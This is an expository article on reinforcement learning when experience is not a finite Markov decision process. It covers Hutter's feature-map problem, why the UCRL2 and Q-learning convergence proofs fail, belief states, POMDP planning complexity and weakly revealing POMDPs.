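# Reinforcement learning for general agents whose experience is not a finite-state Markov decision process

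## What does standard reinforcement learning assume, and what does a general agent face?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its methods have produced strong players of backgammon, Go and video games, and its theory includes proofs that some simple algorithms eventually act as well as possible. Most of those proofs assume that the agent moves among a finite number of situations, that it can tell which one it is in, and that the odds of what comes next depend only on the current situation and the agent's action, not on how the agent got there. Such a world is called a finite Markov decision process, or finite MDP.

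A robot in a city may need to use something it saw last week, and it never encounters exactly the same situation twice, so its experience does not fit a finite-state Markov decision process (MDP). Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, stated the resulting problem in two papers, *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) and *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009). The mismatch remains. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the MDP before any algorithm, while *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) describes the assumption as an idealisation that often holds only in simulated environments.

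### The interaction cycle

At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ, then takes an action aₜ. For a robot, the observations might be camera images and the actions limb movements. For a chess program, the reward might be 0 at every step except the last, where it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same interface also fits very complicated worlds. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web, with keystrokes and mouse movements as actions and monitor pixels as observations.

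The *history* is the full sequence up to the present step:

hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ o₂r₂a₂ … oₜrₜ

(Some writers let the agent act first. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the two conventions are logically equivalent.)

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. An *environment* μ gives the probability μ(o′r′ | h, a) that observation o′ and reward r′ follow when the agent takes action a after history h. Both probabilities may depend on any part of the history in any way. An environment with no restriction on this dependence is called a *history-based process*.

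The agent wants a lot of reward over the long run, but an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. The usual way out is a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. The *value* of a policy after history h is then the expected discounted future reward:

V(h) = expected value of rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The discount factor also sets the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead it looks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a formula for this horizon, by which an agent with γ = 0.99 places all but 1% of its total weight on the next 459 steps. Some theorems instead use the long-run average reward per step, which needs no discount factor. Majeed objects that this average allows an agent to be lazy,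 since a finite stretch of poor reward at the start does not lower it.

The *Q-value* Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward when the agent takes action a after history h and follows some policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(h, a) = Σ μ(o′r′ | h, a) · [ r′ + γ · max Q(hao′r′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next observations and rewards, and the maximum over the next action a′. An agent that knew these Q-values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest one. The equation holds for every history-based process, Markov or not. But the Q-value of each history depends on the Q-values of longer histories, so no finite set of these equations can be solved on its own.

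### The finite MDP

In a finite MDP it does close. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the standard definition: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a bounded reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor, and a distribution over starting states. The observation is the state. The *Markov property* is the requirement that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that the earlier past adds nothing. The Bellman equation becomes

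Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Ten states and four actions give forty unknown numbers and forty equations. If the agent knows T and R, a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

If the agent does not know T and R, it can estimate them by counting. Hutter estimates T(s′ | s, a) as the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. The estimate improves as the agent returns to s and tries a again, which is why it matters that the set of states is finite. Leike remarks that algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times, or even infinitely often.

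### When is a state sufficient?

Some real problems have this form, or nearly. Hutter's first example is chess against a fixed opponent, where the agent needs only the current board to play well. The "board" has to include a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has already moved, because the rules on castling and repeated positions depend on them. The opponent must be fixed because one who learns from earlier games plays differently on the same board in the tenth game than in the first, so the board no longer gives the agent all it needs.

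The other example is a moving object. One snapshot of its position does not tell an observer where it will be next, since the object could be travelling in either direction. Two successive positions do. With no force acting on the object, and writing xₜ for its position at step t,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

and the difference in brackets is simply the velocity. A known force that depends only on position adds one more term, which the observer can compute from xₜ. So the latest observation is not a sufficient state, but the latest two together are.

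In both cases a state is a way of grouping histories. All chess games that reach the same board position fall into one group, because they have the same prospects from there on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that game theorists start from the tree of all possible histories and derive states as classes of equivalent histories, whereas reinforcement learning researchers start from states and build the tree from them. A general agent is in the game theorist's position, because it starts with a history and has to derive any states from it. A *feature map* φ is a function that groups histories by assigning each one to a state.

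### From MDPs to arbitrary histories

Environments fall into classes according to how much of the past they use, and each class in the table contains the one above it.

| Class | What the next observation and reward depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP | The latest observation and action | Chess against a fixed opponent |
| k-th order MDP | The latest k observations and the actions among them | A moving object (k = 2) |
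| Finite POMDP | A hidden state, one of finitely many | A signal seen once that matters at some unknown later time |
| History-based process | The whole history, in any way | A reward that depends on an unbounded count |

An agent can turn a k-th order MDP into an ordinary one by treating its last k observations, with the actions in between, as a single state. This makes the set of states larger. With ten possible observations, two actions and k = 5, there can be 1.6 million of them. Leike reports that most games for the Atari 2600 console are MDPs once the agent combines four successive screen frames into one observation. The number of states is finite, but that helps little because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 256¹²⁸ states, a number with over 300 digits. Leike adds that most of these states can't be reached in play.

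In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only observations that indirectly reflect the state of an underlying MDP. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows which of two doors at the far end holds a reward, and the corridor's length varies at random without limit. A few hidden states describe this problem completely, but no fixed number of recent observations is sure to include the light. An agent that knows the rules of a POMDP can use its history to compute a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state, and this belief is a sufficient state. But the belief can take infinitely many values, so using it as the state does not give a finite MDP.

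Some environments cannot be modelled even with finitely many hidden states. In one simple example, the observations are coin flips and the reward is 1 exactly when heads and tails have come up equally often so far. The reward depends on the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit, so no finite set of hidden states can track it. The process is history-based but is not a finite POMDP. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) describes history-based environments as arguably the most general class.

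Any environment has the Markov property if the state is the whole history, because the state then leaves out nothing from the past. Leike uses this to show that any environment is a POMDP with infinitely many states. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, likewise observe that an agent loses nothing if its memory can hold complete histories. But using the whole history as the state is useless for learning. Each history is longer than the one before, so an agent living through a single stream of experience never meets the same one twice. Every count in the estimate of T is therefore 0 or 1, and the agent cannot average over repeated visits. Majeed describes the history-based process as an MDP with countably many states in which "no state ever repeats".

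Restarts are of limited help. If the environment restarts every twenty steps, histories can in principle recur, but even with only two actions and two possible observations (counting the reward as part of the observation), there are about 550 billion histories of length twenty. The learner needs to group histories into states that are coarse enough to recur but fine enough to preserve the relevant information. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the MDP as the special case in which a state can replace the history without loss of optimality.

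### How real environments depart from the finite MDP

People often call everything that is difficult about the real world "non-Markovian". The term covers several different difficulties, and two of those described below can arise even in a finite MDP.

**Hidden state.** In Leike's example, a supermarket shopper has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it. Kar and colleagues describe a chatbot whose user answers "yes", which the chatbot can't interpret without the earlier conversation. Dong and colleagues construct a service station where the rate at which customers arrive depends on the station's reputation, which is set by the longest service time among the last dozen customers served. The agent sees arrivals and departures but not the reputation, and its own slow service may be keeping customers away.

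**Infinitely many states.** An agent on the Web will not run out of new pages. Leike argues from physics that the agent's surroundings may have only finitely many states, because any system of finite volume and energy holds a finite amount of information. Dong and colleagues still treat the number as effectively infinite, because a finite number helps the learner only if states recur within the agent's working life.

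**Change over time.** The environment's rules may drift, so that the same action in what looks like the same state has different results at different times. Adding a clock to the state formally restores the Markov property, but then no state ever recurs, which is also the problem with using the whole history as the state. Other learners are an important source of change. Leike points out that a learning agent is not itself Markov, because its behaviour depends on everything it has experienced, so an environment that contains one is not an MDP for any other agent.

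**Rewards that depend on the past.** The transitions between states may be Markov while the reward is not. *Reducing Planning Complexity* notes that a designer might reward two winning chess positions differently depending on the strategy that led to them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) defines this case as an ordinary MDP plus a reward function on sequences of states. If a small automaton can track the relevant part of the past, then pairs (s, q) of environment state and automaton state form an MDP again. But a naive learner that has learned what an action does in (s, q) must learn it again in (s, q′), even though the action has the same effect on the environment in both.

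**Traps.** A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward. An Atari player who loses starts again, but Leike's robot that drives off a cliff learns nothing from it. A finite MDP can contain traps, but many learning theorems exclude them by also assuming, for instance, that the process is *ergodic* (its long-run averages settle down and do not depend on where it started), or that every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

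**Ignorance of the rules.** Planning means finding the best policy in a known environment. It may take enormous computation, but the goal is well defined. Hutter remarks that when the environment is unknown, even saying what it means to maximise expected reward is a conceptual challenge. If the unknown environment also contains a trap, any agent can fail. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, with no way back and no clue which is which. This is a finite MDP with three states, and an agent that knew the rules would pick the right door. Without that knowledge, it can only guess, however good its memory.

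These difficulties are distinct, so solving one may not help with another. A longer memory helps the shopper but not the robot at the bottom of the cliff. Computing a belief deals with hidden state, but it requires the environment's rules, which a learner doesn't have. Dong and colleagues drop three other assumptions that theorists often make: that the environment restarts from time to time, that the agent can assess the best policy within a manageable period, and that it knows in advance how long it will run.

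Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discussed poker in the 1998 edition of the field's standard textbook and concluded that the lack of a perfect Markov state is "probably not a severe problem" for a learning agent. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) quotes them and agrees that poker programs have succeeded in tournaments while ignoring their opponents' past play and visible behaviour. This is evidence that a crude state can be good enough. But poker has fixed rules and players can always be dealt a new hand, so the example does not show whether a crude state is good enough when there are traps or the rules change. It also does not show how to tell in advance which crude states will be good enough.

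### Hutter's statement of the problem

According to Hutter, work on narrow artificial intelligence deals with environments that are known (puzzles with toy blocks), essentially known (chess, where the program can model its opponent as a perfect player), or drawn from a small class (the control of lifts or traffic). A general agent should do well across a large range of environments while assuming as little as possible about them, perhaps only that they have some structure. It faces, in his words, "a non-ergodic partially observable uncertain unknown environment". Experience can be hard to get, the agent does not yet have a model that could generate practice data, and it cannot reset the environment.

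Efficient methods existed for small finite MDPs, but Hutter judged the algorithms for hidden or continuous states much more brittle. The practical approach was therefore to reduce a complex problem to a finite MDP. Hutter wrote in 2008 that extracting the right state from raw observations was "an art performed by human designers". Designers could list image features that might help a robot with a camera in an unfamiliar place, but they could not know beforehand which ones would.

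Hutter asked how the agent could do this for itself. Using only its own history, and perhaps some generic background knowledge, the agent should find a feature map φ that makes the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards behave approximately like one from a small MDP. The map leaves the rewards unchanged, because the agent is trying to maximize them. A map that never merges two histories keeps every detail, but it gives each history its own state, so the state space is not small. Discarding detail can remove relevant information, and what is relevant depends on the task. Someone driving a car can ignore small nuances of an image, but a buyer needs them to tell an original painting from a copy.

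To compare maps, Hutter proposed a criterion based on how briefly each one lets the agent encode its experience. He presented the approach as a scaled-down, practical counterpart to AIXI, his ideal agent that weighs every computable environment by simplicity and evidence. His examples of chess, moving objects and hidden states show that many problems reduce to finite MDPs, at least approximately. He identified another important question, which is what problems can usefully be reduced this way.

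## Which proofs fail when experience is not Markov?

The theorems about finite MDPs rely on two properties: states recur, and each state contains all the relevant information about the past. If an agent uses its whole history as the state, no state recurs, whereas if it uses only its latest observation, the state usually lacks some of the relevant information. Which proofs fail, and at which step, depends on which property is missing.

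### Estimating the rules by counting

Estimating T(s′ | s, a) by counting works in a finite MDP because the next state is drawn from the same distribution on every visit to (s, a), so the observed frequencies converge to T(s′ | s, a) as the number of visits grows.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called UCRL2 on counts of this kind. UCRL2 also tracks how wrong its estimates could be. After N visits to the pair (s, a), it treats a transition rule as plausible if its probabilities for that pair differ from the estimated ones, added up over all next states, by at most

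√( 14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step, and δ is the risk of error the user accepts. Quadrupling the number of visits halves the margin, apart from the slow growth of the logarithm.

When whole histories are the states, N is never more than 1, and UCRL2 treats 0 visits as 1, so the margin is always greater than 3. The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, so every transition rule stays plausible and the agent learns nothing about what its actions do.

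With coarser states, the agent again visits the same states repeatedly, but its estimated transition probabilities can converge to misleading values. For example, an agent might record only the position of a ball that rolls back and forth along a track. In the middle of the track, half of the recorded moves go left and half go right. The agent's estimates therefore converge to 0.5 for each direction, and more data will not correct them, even though the ball there always continues in the direction it was already moving.

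### Solving for the values

After estimating T and R, the agent must use them to compute values. For example, suppose an MDP has a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. The equation is solvable because the same unknown appears on both sides.

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the equations over histories, which only refer forward to longer ones, are not self-consistency conditions in this sense. Writing the same constant reward in terms of histories gives

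V(h₁) = 1 + 0.9·V(h₂),  V(h₂) = 1 + 0.9·V(h₃),  and so on.

Setting every V(hₜ) to 10 solves these equations, but so does V(hₜ) = 10 + c/0.9ᵗ for any number c. To rule out the other solutions, we have to add that values lie between 0 and 10, which doesn't follow from the equations.

So the values of histories are well defined but hard to compute. An agent that knew the rules could stop the calculation after n steps, with an error of at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 0.01 at n = 66. But with two possible observations, two rewards and two actions, every step multiplies the number of histories by 8, so there are 8⁶⁶, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, histories of 66 steps.

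A proof by Hutter shows exactly where the Markov property is needed. Suppose a feature map φ groups histories into the states of a finite MDP. Let d be the largest gap between the optimal Q-value of a history and that of its state in the MDP.

1. Expand the Q-value of history h by one step, into the next reward plus γ times the value of the next history.
2. Replace the value of the next history with the value of its state. This changes the result by at most γd.
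3. Add up the probabilities of all observations that lead to the same next state. The agent now has the probability of each next state and reward, given h.
4. Replace this with the MDP's probability, given only the state and action. The result is the Q-value of the state.

The gap was d, and the steps changed the value by at most γd, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0. The Markov property enters only at step 4. Without it, two histories in the same state can have different probabilities for what comes next, and this argument puts no limit on d. (The rest of Hutter's paper looks for weaker conditions that still work.)

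### Bounding the loss while the agent learns

UCRL2 uses its visit counts to determine which MDPs are plausible. It picks one whose optimal average reward is close to the highest among them, and follows a near-optimal policy for that MDP until it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair. Then it recalculates the plausible set and the policy. The agent either earns a lot of reward because the optimistic guess was right, or visits the pairs it was wrong about, which shrinks their margins of error.

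The *regret* after T steps is the reward the agent has lost compared with the best long-run average. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) )

D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states for which this number is largest. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

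For ten states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about 270 billion steps. That figure comes from a worst-case proof and is probably very loose. How the bound grows with the number of states, S, matters more for a general agent.

The proof uses the assumptions about states in two places. First, the differences between the actual next states and the agent's correct expectations must cancel out over time, whatever happened earlier. They do, because in an MDP the distribution given the present state and action is also the correct distribution given the entire past. Second, the proof adds up the margins of error over the agent's life, each of which shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state-action pair. Because the T steps fall on only S·A different pairs, the agent must keep returning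 to the same ones, and the sum of these 1/√N terms is at most about 2.4·√(SAT). If no pair ever recurred, every term would be 1 and the sum would be T, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

The diameter is also a problem. With histories as states it is infinite, because no policy leads from a longer history back to a shorter one. (Even in a finite MDP, a finite diameter excludes traps.)

Restarts do not make the bound useful either. With the eightfold growth above, there are 8ᵗ histories of t complete cycles, or about 10¹⁸ at t = 20. An agent that took a million steps per second would need more than 700,000 years to see each of them once.

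No algorithm can avoid the dependence on S in general. Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound: for any algorithm, and for all large enough S, A, D and T, there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). Later work has closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first computationally tractable algorithm whose regret has the best possible order, √(HSAT). H is the span of the optimal bias, roughly how much more total reward an optimal agent collects from the best starting state than from the worst. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) notes that H is never larger than the diameter. The regret still grows with S, and to avoid this a learner has to assume more than that its world is an MDP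 of a certain size.

The theory does allow for some change in the rules. If the MDP changes ℓ − 1 times and its diameter never exceeds D, a version of UCRL2 that restarts on a schedule has regret of at most

65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √( A · log(T/δ) )

This bound is useful if changes are rare. If the rules change at every step, ℓ equals T and the bound is again proportional to T. Jaksch and colleagues also cite a result that an opponent who chooses rewards in response to the learner's history can force a loss proportional to T.

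### Q-learning and its moving target

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, doesn't estimate the rules at all. After each step it moves one estimate a little towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r′ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

*Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, gives a standard proof that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values in a finite MDP. On average, the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with the current estimates. This operation is a *contraction*, which means that the largest error in its result is at most γ times the largest error in the current estimates. The step size α shrinks over time, which averages out the noise in the targets.

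The contraction argument needs every update to move the estimates towards the same fixed point. Majeed and Hutter explain in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* that an MDP has one contraction with one fixed point, whereas without the Markov property each history has its own contraction, and these may have different fixed points.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives a small example of what can go wrong. (The numbers below follow from setting the paper's reward R to 1 and γ to 0.9.) The world has two hidden states, 1 and 2, which look the same to the agent. The correct action is A in state 1 and B in state 2. The correct action earns +1 and moves the world to the other state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged.

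If the agent updated only in state 1, its estimates would converge to Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 8. If it updated only in state 2, they would converge to Q(A) = 8 and Q(B) = 10. But the agent can't tell the states apart, so it has a single pair of estimates, and updates in state 1 move them toward different values than updates in state 2.

Singh and colleagues proved that the estimates still converge if the agent explores with a fixed random policy that tries every action. The limit solves an averaged Bellman equation, which weights each hidden state by how often the exploring agent is in it. Suppose the agent explores by taking A 80% of the time. The world is always in state 2 after A and in state 1 after B, so the agent spends 80% of its time in state 2, where A is wrong. A earns −0.6 on average and B earns +0.6, and the estimates converge to Q(A) = 4.8 and Q(B) = 6. An agent that follows these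 estimates takes B every time. It earns at most one +1 and then −1 forever, which is worth at most −8, not the estimated 6.

If it had explored with B 80% of the time, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion and done just as badly. In a finite MDP, how an agent explores doesn't affect the limit, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

More recent theorems show that this averaging happens quite generally. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved convergence for finitely many perceived states and actions if long-run averages converge and every state-action pair keeps recurring. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves a similar result for a fixed random policy. In both, the limit solves the Bellman equation of an averaged model. *Reinforcement Learning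 with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* calls such a model the "stationary regime MDP". So Q-learning often converges without the Markov property, but the limit may be of little use for choosing actions. Majeed and Hutter repaired the proof for the case where all the contractions share a fixed point.

Q-learning can even abandon the best policy when it starts there. In an example by Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, the agent makes two choices in a row and gets a reward at the end that depends on both:

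| | Second action 0 | Second action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First action 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First action 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy takes action 1 twice and earns 2. But the agent doesn't remember its first action when it makes the second choice. Both first actions lead to the same observation with no immediate reward, so Q-learning gives them the same value and the agent ends up taking each about half the time. At the second choice, action 0 then earns 0.5 on average and action 1 earns 0, so the agent switches to action 0 and earns 1 or 0 from then on.

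The one-step target is part of the cause. Pendrith and McGarity showed that the best memoryless policy is stable if the agent instead averages the total rewards that actually follow each choice, without discounting. The agent may still not find that policy. Taking action 0 twice earns only 1, but it is also stable because changing either choice alone lowers the reward.

### The best policy may need memory

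In a finite MDP, an agent that knows the optimal Q-values can act optimally by taking the best action in each state, without memory, randomness or a clock. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million such policies, and at least one is as good as any policy that does use them. This is because Q(s, a) doesn't depend on how the agent reached s. The best action in s is therefore the same on every visit, and choosing it never conflicts with choosing the best action in another state.

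Hidden state breaks this argument. Here is how four policies do in the two-state world, if the agent knows that it starts in state 1:

| Policy | Rewards | Value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate A, B, A, B, … | +1 at every step | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always A | +1, then −1 forever | −8 |
| Always B | −1 forever | −10 |

The only deterministic policies without memory or a clock are the two constant ones, and the better of them is worth −8. The coin does much better. Because the start is known, a coin that lands on A about 53% of the time is better still, but only by 0.03. Alternating is as good as seeing the hidden state. If the agent doesn't know where it starts, alternating leads to at most one wrong step, which would lower its value to 8.

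Singh and colleagues concluded that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. They make the loss large by increasing the reward size R, but it is severe even when rewards are fixed at +1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, all values then lie between −10 and 10, and the best policy that always takes the same action falls 18 short of the optimum, which is 90% of the range. In general, the loss is a fraction γ of the range, so it approaches the whole range as γ approaches 1.

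They also found that a best policy, in the usual sense, may not exist when states are hidden. In an MDP, one policy maximises the value of every state at once. With hidden states, there may be no memoryless policy that maximises the value of every observation, because changing the policy also changes how likely each hidden state is given an observation. They recommended maximising average reward per step instead.

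The agent can solve the two-state world by remembering only its last action. The world is always in state 2 after A and in state 1 after B, so taking the last action as the state gives an ordinary two-state MDP. The optimal policy is to do the opposite of the last action, which is again deterministic.

Most summaries of the past are not this good, and an agent with an imperfect one may still gain from randomizing its actions or using a clock. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives examples of both. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) describes a world with three hidden states and a single observation in which the best memoryless policy takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time. Allowing random policies makes the search harder, because there are infinitely many probabilities to choose from instead of a finite list of deterministic policies.

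An agent that remembers its whole history doesn't need randomness because, as Hutter notes, there is always a deterministic optimal policy over whole histories. But complete memory doesn't repair the other proofs, and adding memory can weaken their guarantees. In the world with two observations, two rewards and two actions, each extra cycle the agent remembers multiplies the number of states by 8. The number of steps that UCRL2's guarantee requires depends on the square of the number of states, so it rises at least 64-fold if the diameter stays the same.

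Once the agent in the two-state world remembers its last action, its states recur, the Bellman equation holds over those states, and Q-learning has a single target. But the agent needs to know the world's rules to see that it should remember its last action. Without that knowledge, it has to find a small, sufficient summary of its history for itself, or rely on some other structure in the world that lets it apply what it learned from one history to another. This isn't always feasible, even when the world is guaranteed to have only finitely many hidden states.

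## Which kinds of hidden structure can be learned efficiently?

Observations can fail to be Markov even when a small, finite mechanism produces them. An agent that learned the mechanism could track its state and use methods for finite MDPs. The number of trials needed to learn the mechanism depends less on its size than on how much of it shows in the observations.

### The belief state

Suppose a switch is in position 1 or 2, with equal probability, and stays there. The agent can't see the switch, but at every step it gets a sensor reading that has a 75% chance of being right, independent of the other readings. After one reading of 1, the agent should put probability 0.75 on position 1. A second reading of 1 raises this to 0.9. If the third reading is 2, the probability falls back to 0.75.

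These probabilities are the agent's belief. In general, the agent computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b, its action a and the new observation o, using Bayes' rule:

b′(x′) ∝ P(o | x′) · Σ T(x′ | x, a) · b(x)

The sum runs over all hidden states x, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The update uses nothing else from the past, and the belief also determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The belief therefore has the Markov property. In the example, the histories "1" and "1, 1, 2" lead to the same belief, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting which of them occurred.

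The belief is sufficient only if the agent knows the environment's rules, P and T, or, as Kar and colleagues add, has estimated them accurately. An agent that mistook the sensor for a fair coin would keep its belief at 0.5 whatever it saw, and so would treat all histories alike.

If only finitely many beliefs can occur, they can serve as the states of a finite MDP, as Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) prove in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*. In the two-state world where the agent had to alternate between A and B, there are at most three beliefs: unsure, certain of state 1 and certain of state 2. In the switch example there are infinitely many, because the belief depends on how many more 1s than 2s the agent has seen. A planner can make the number finite by rounding the probabilities, but it still grows rapidly with the number of hidden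 states. Rounding to multiples of 0.1 gives 92,378 possible beliefs over 10 hidden states and about 20 million over 20.

### Planning with known rules

For a fully observed MDP with known rules, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the same task is PSPACE-complete when states are partially observed. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to need more than polynomial time.

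The theorem covers the worst case over a finite number of steps and does not limit the size of the policy. Restricting the search to policies with short descriptions makes the problem only slightly easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the restricted problem in a class between NP and PSPACE, so it is still intractable as far as anyone knows. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

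The problem is PSPACE-hard even if a policy only has to come within a fixed margin of the optimum. The 1987 proof did not show this. As Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, that proof only rules out getting exponentially close to the optimum. Later proofs established the stronger result.

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. This holds for discounted, undiscounted and average reward. The result matters less with discounting, because a planner can still compute the optimal value to within any chosen margin by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. It then fails to decide only when the value is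 too close to the threshold for that margin. Without discounting, even approximating the optimal value is undecidable.

### The combination lock

Learning has a separate difficulty that would remain even with unlimited computing power. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a combination lock that has two hidden states, "good" and "bad". The lock starts good and stays good as long as the agent takes the correct action for each step. One wrong action makes it bad until the end of the episode. The observations are the same in both states until the last step, when the agent gets a reward of 1 if the lock is still good and 0 otherwise.

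With two actions and a code of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, and a failed episode rules out exactly one of them. An agent that starts with no idea of the code needs 524,288 episodes for an even chance of opening the lock, and no method needs fewer. With 40 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion possible codes. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the code.

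In a combination lock problem, planning is trivial because an agent that knew the rules would enter the code. Memory helps little, since a complete record of past failures only saves the agent from repeating them. The lock is also small, with two hidden states per step.

If the agent could see whether the lock was good or bad, it would need at most 21 episodes. It would notice a wrong action immediately, and because there are only two actions, it would then know the correct one for that step. It could make at most 20 mistakes before it knew the whole code.

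### Observations that reveal enough

Even a weak hint removes most of the difficulty. Suppose the lock has a lamp that is green 60% of the time when the lock is good and 40% of the time when it is bad. The agent can then find the code one step at a time. It tries the same first action in 300 episodes and counts how often the lamp is green right after. If the lamp is green more than half the time, that action is probably correct, and otherwise the other one is. The agent then does the same for each later step. The whole search takes 6,000 episodes, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of any mistake is below 5%.

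The number of episodes needed rises quickly as the hint gets weaker. If the lamp is green 51% of the time in the good state and 49% in the bad one, the same method needs about 30,000 episodes per step, or 600,000 altogether, which is no better than trying codes at random.

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition. At each step, a table gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The table converts the agent's belief into a prediction of what it will see. A POMDP is *α-weakly revealing* if any difference between two beliefs produces a difference between the predictions that is at least α times as large. Formally, α is a lower bound on the table's smallest singular value, with one singular value for each hidden state. α is 0.2 and 0.02 for the two lamps above, and 0 for the original lock.

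The condition compares beliefs because comparing individual states isn't enough. For example, a lamp might be green with probability 0.2 in state 1, 0.8 in state 2 and 0.5 in state 3. Any two states differ clearly, but an agent certain of state 3 makes the same prediction as one split evenly between states 1 and 2, so the next observation can't distinguish the two beliefs. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning remains hard under a condition that only compares pairs of states, given a standard conjecture about computation.

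Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm called OMLE for weakly revealing POMDPs. Like UCRL2, it is optimistic:

1. It keeps every α-weakly revealing model that explains the data so far nearly as well as the best one does.
2. From these it chooses the model that promises the most reward, together with that model's best policy.
3. It follows the policy for one episode, adds the result to its data and starts again.

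If the reward is lower than the model predicted, the model was wrong about something. The observations reveal enough about the hidden state that the error also shows up in the data, and the algorithm eventually discards the model. Over k episodes, the regret is at most √k times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, 1/α and a logarithmic term. The dependence on 1/α is unavoidable because, for some weakly revealing POMDPs, every algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/α unless it searches through exponentially many action sequences.

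A POMDP with more hidden states than observations can't satisfy this condition, but the agent can use several successive observations instead. If the state of the three-state lamp doesn't change, two green lights in a row have probability 0.25 in state 3, but 0.34 if states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so two readings can distinguish beliefs that one reading can't. Liu and colleagues extended their guarantee to POMDPs in which the next m observations reveal enough about the hidden state. The number of episodes needed then depends on Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and they proved that a factor of about Aᵐ⁻¹ is unavoidable. As with the combination lock, if the agent has to perform a particular sequence of actions before its observations reveal the state, it has to search for that sequence.

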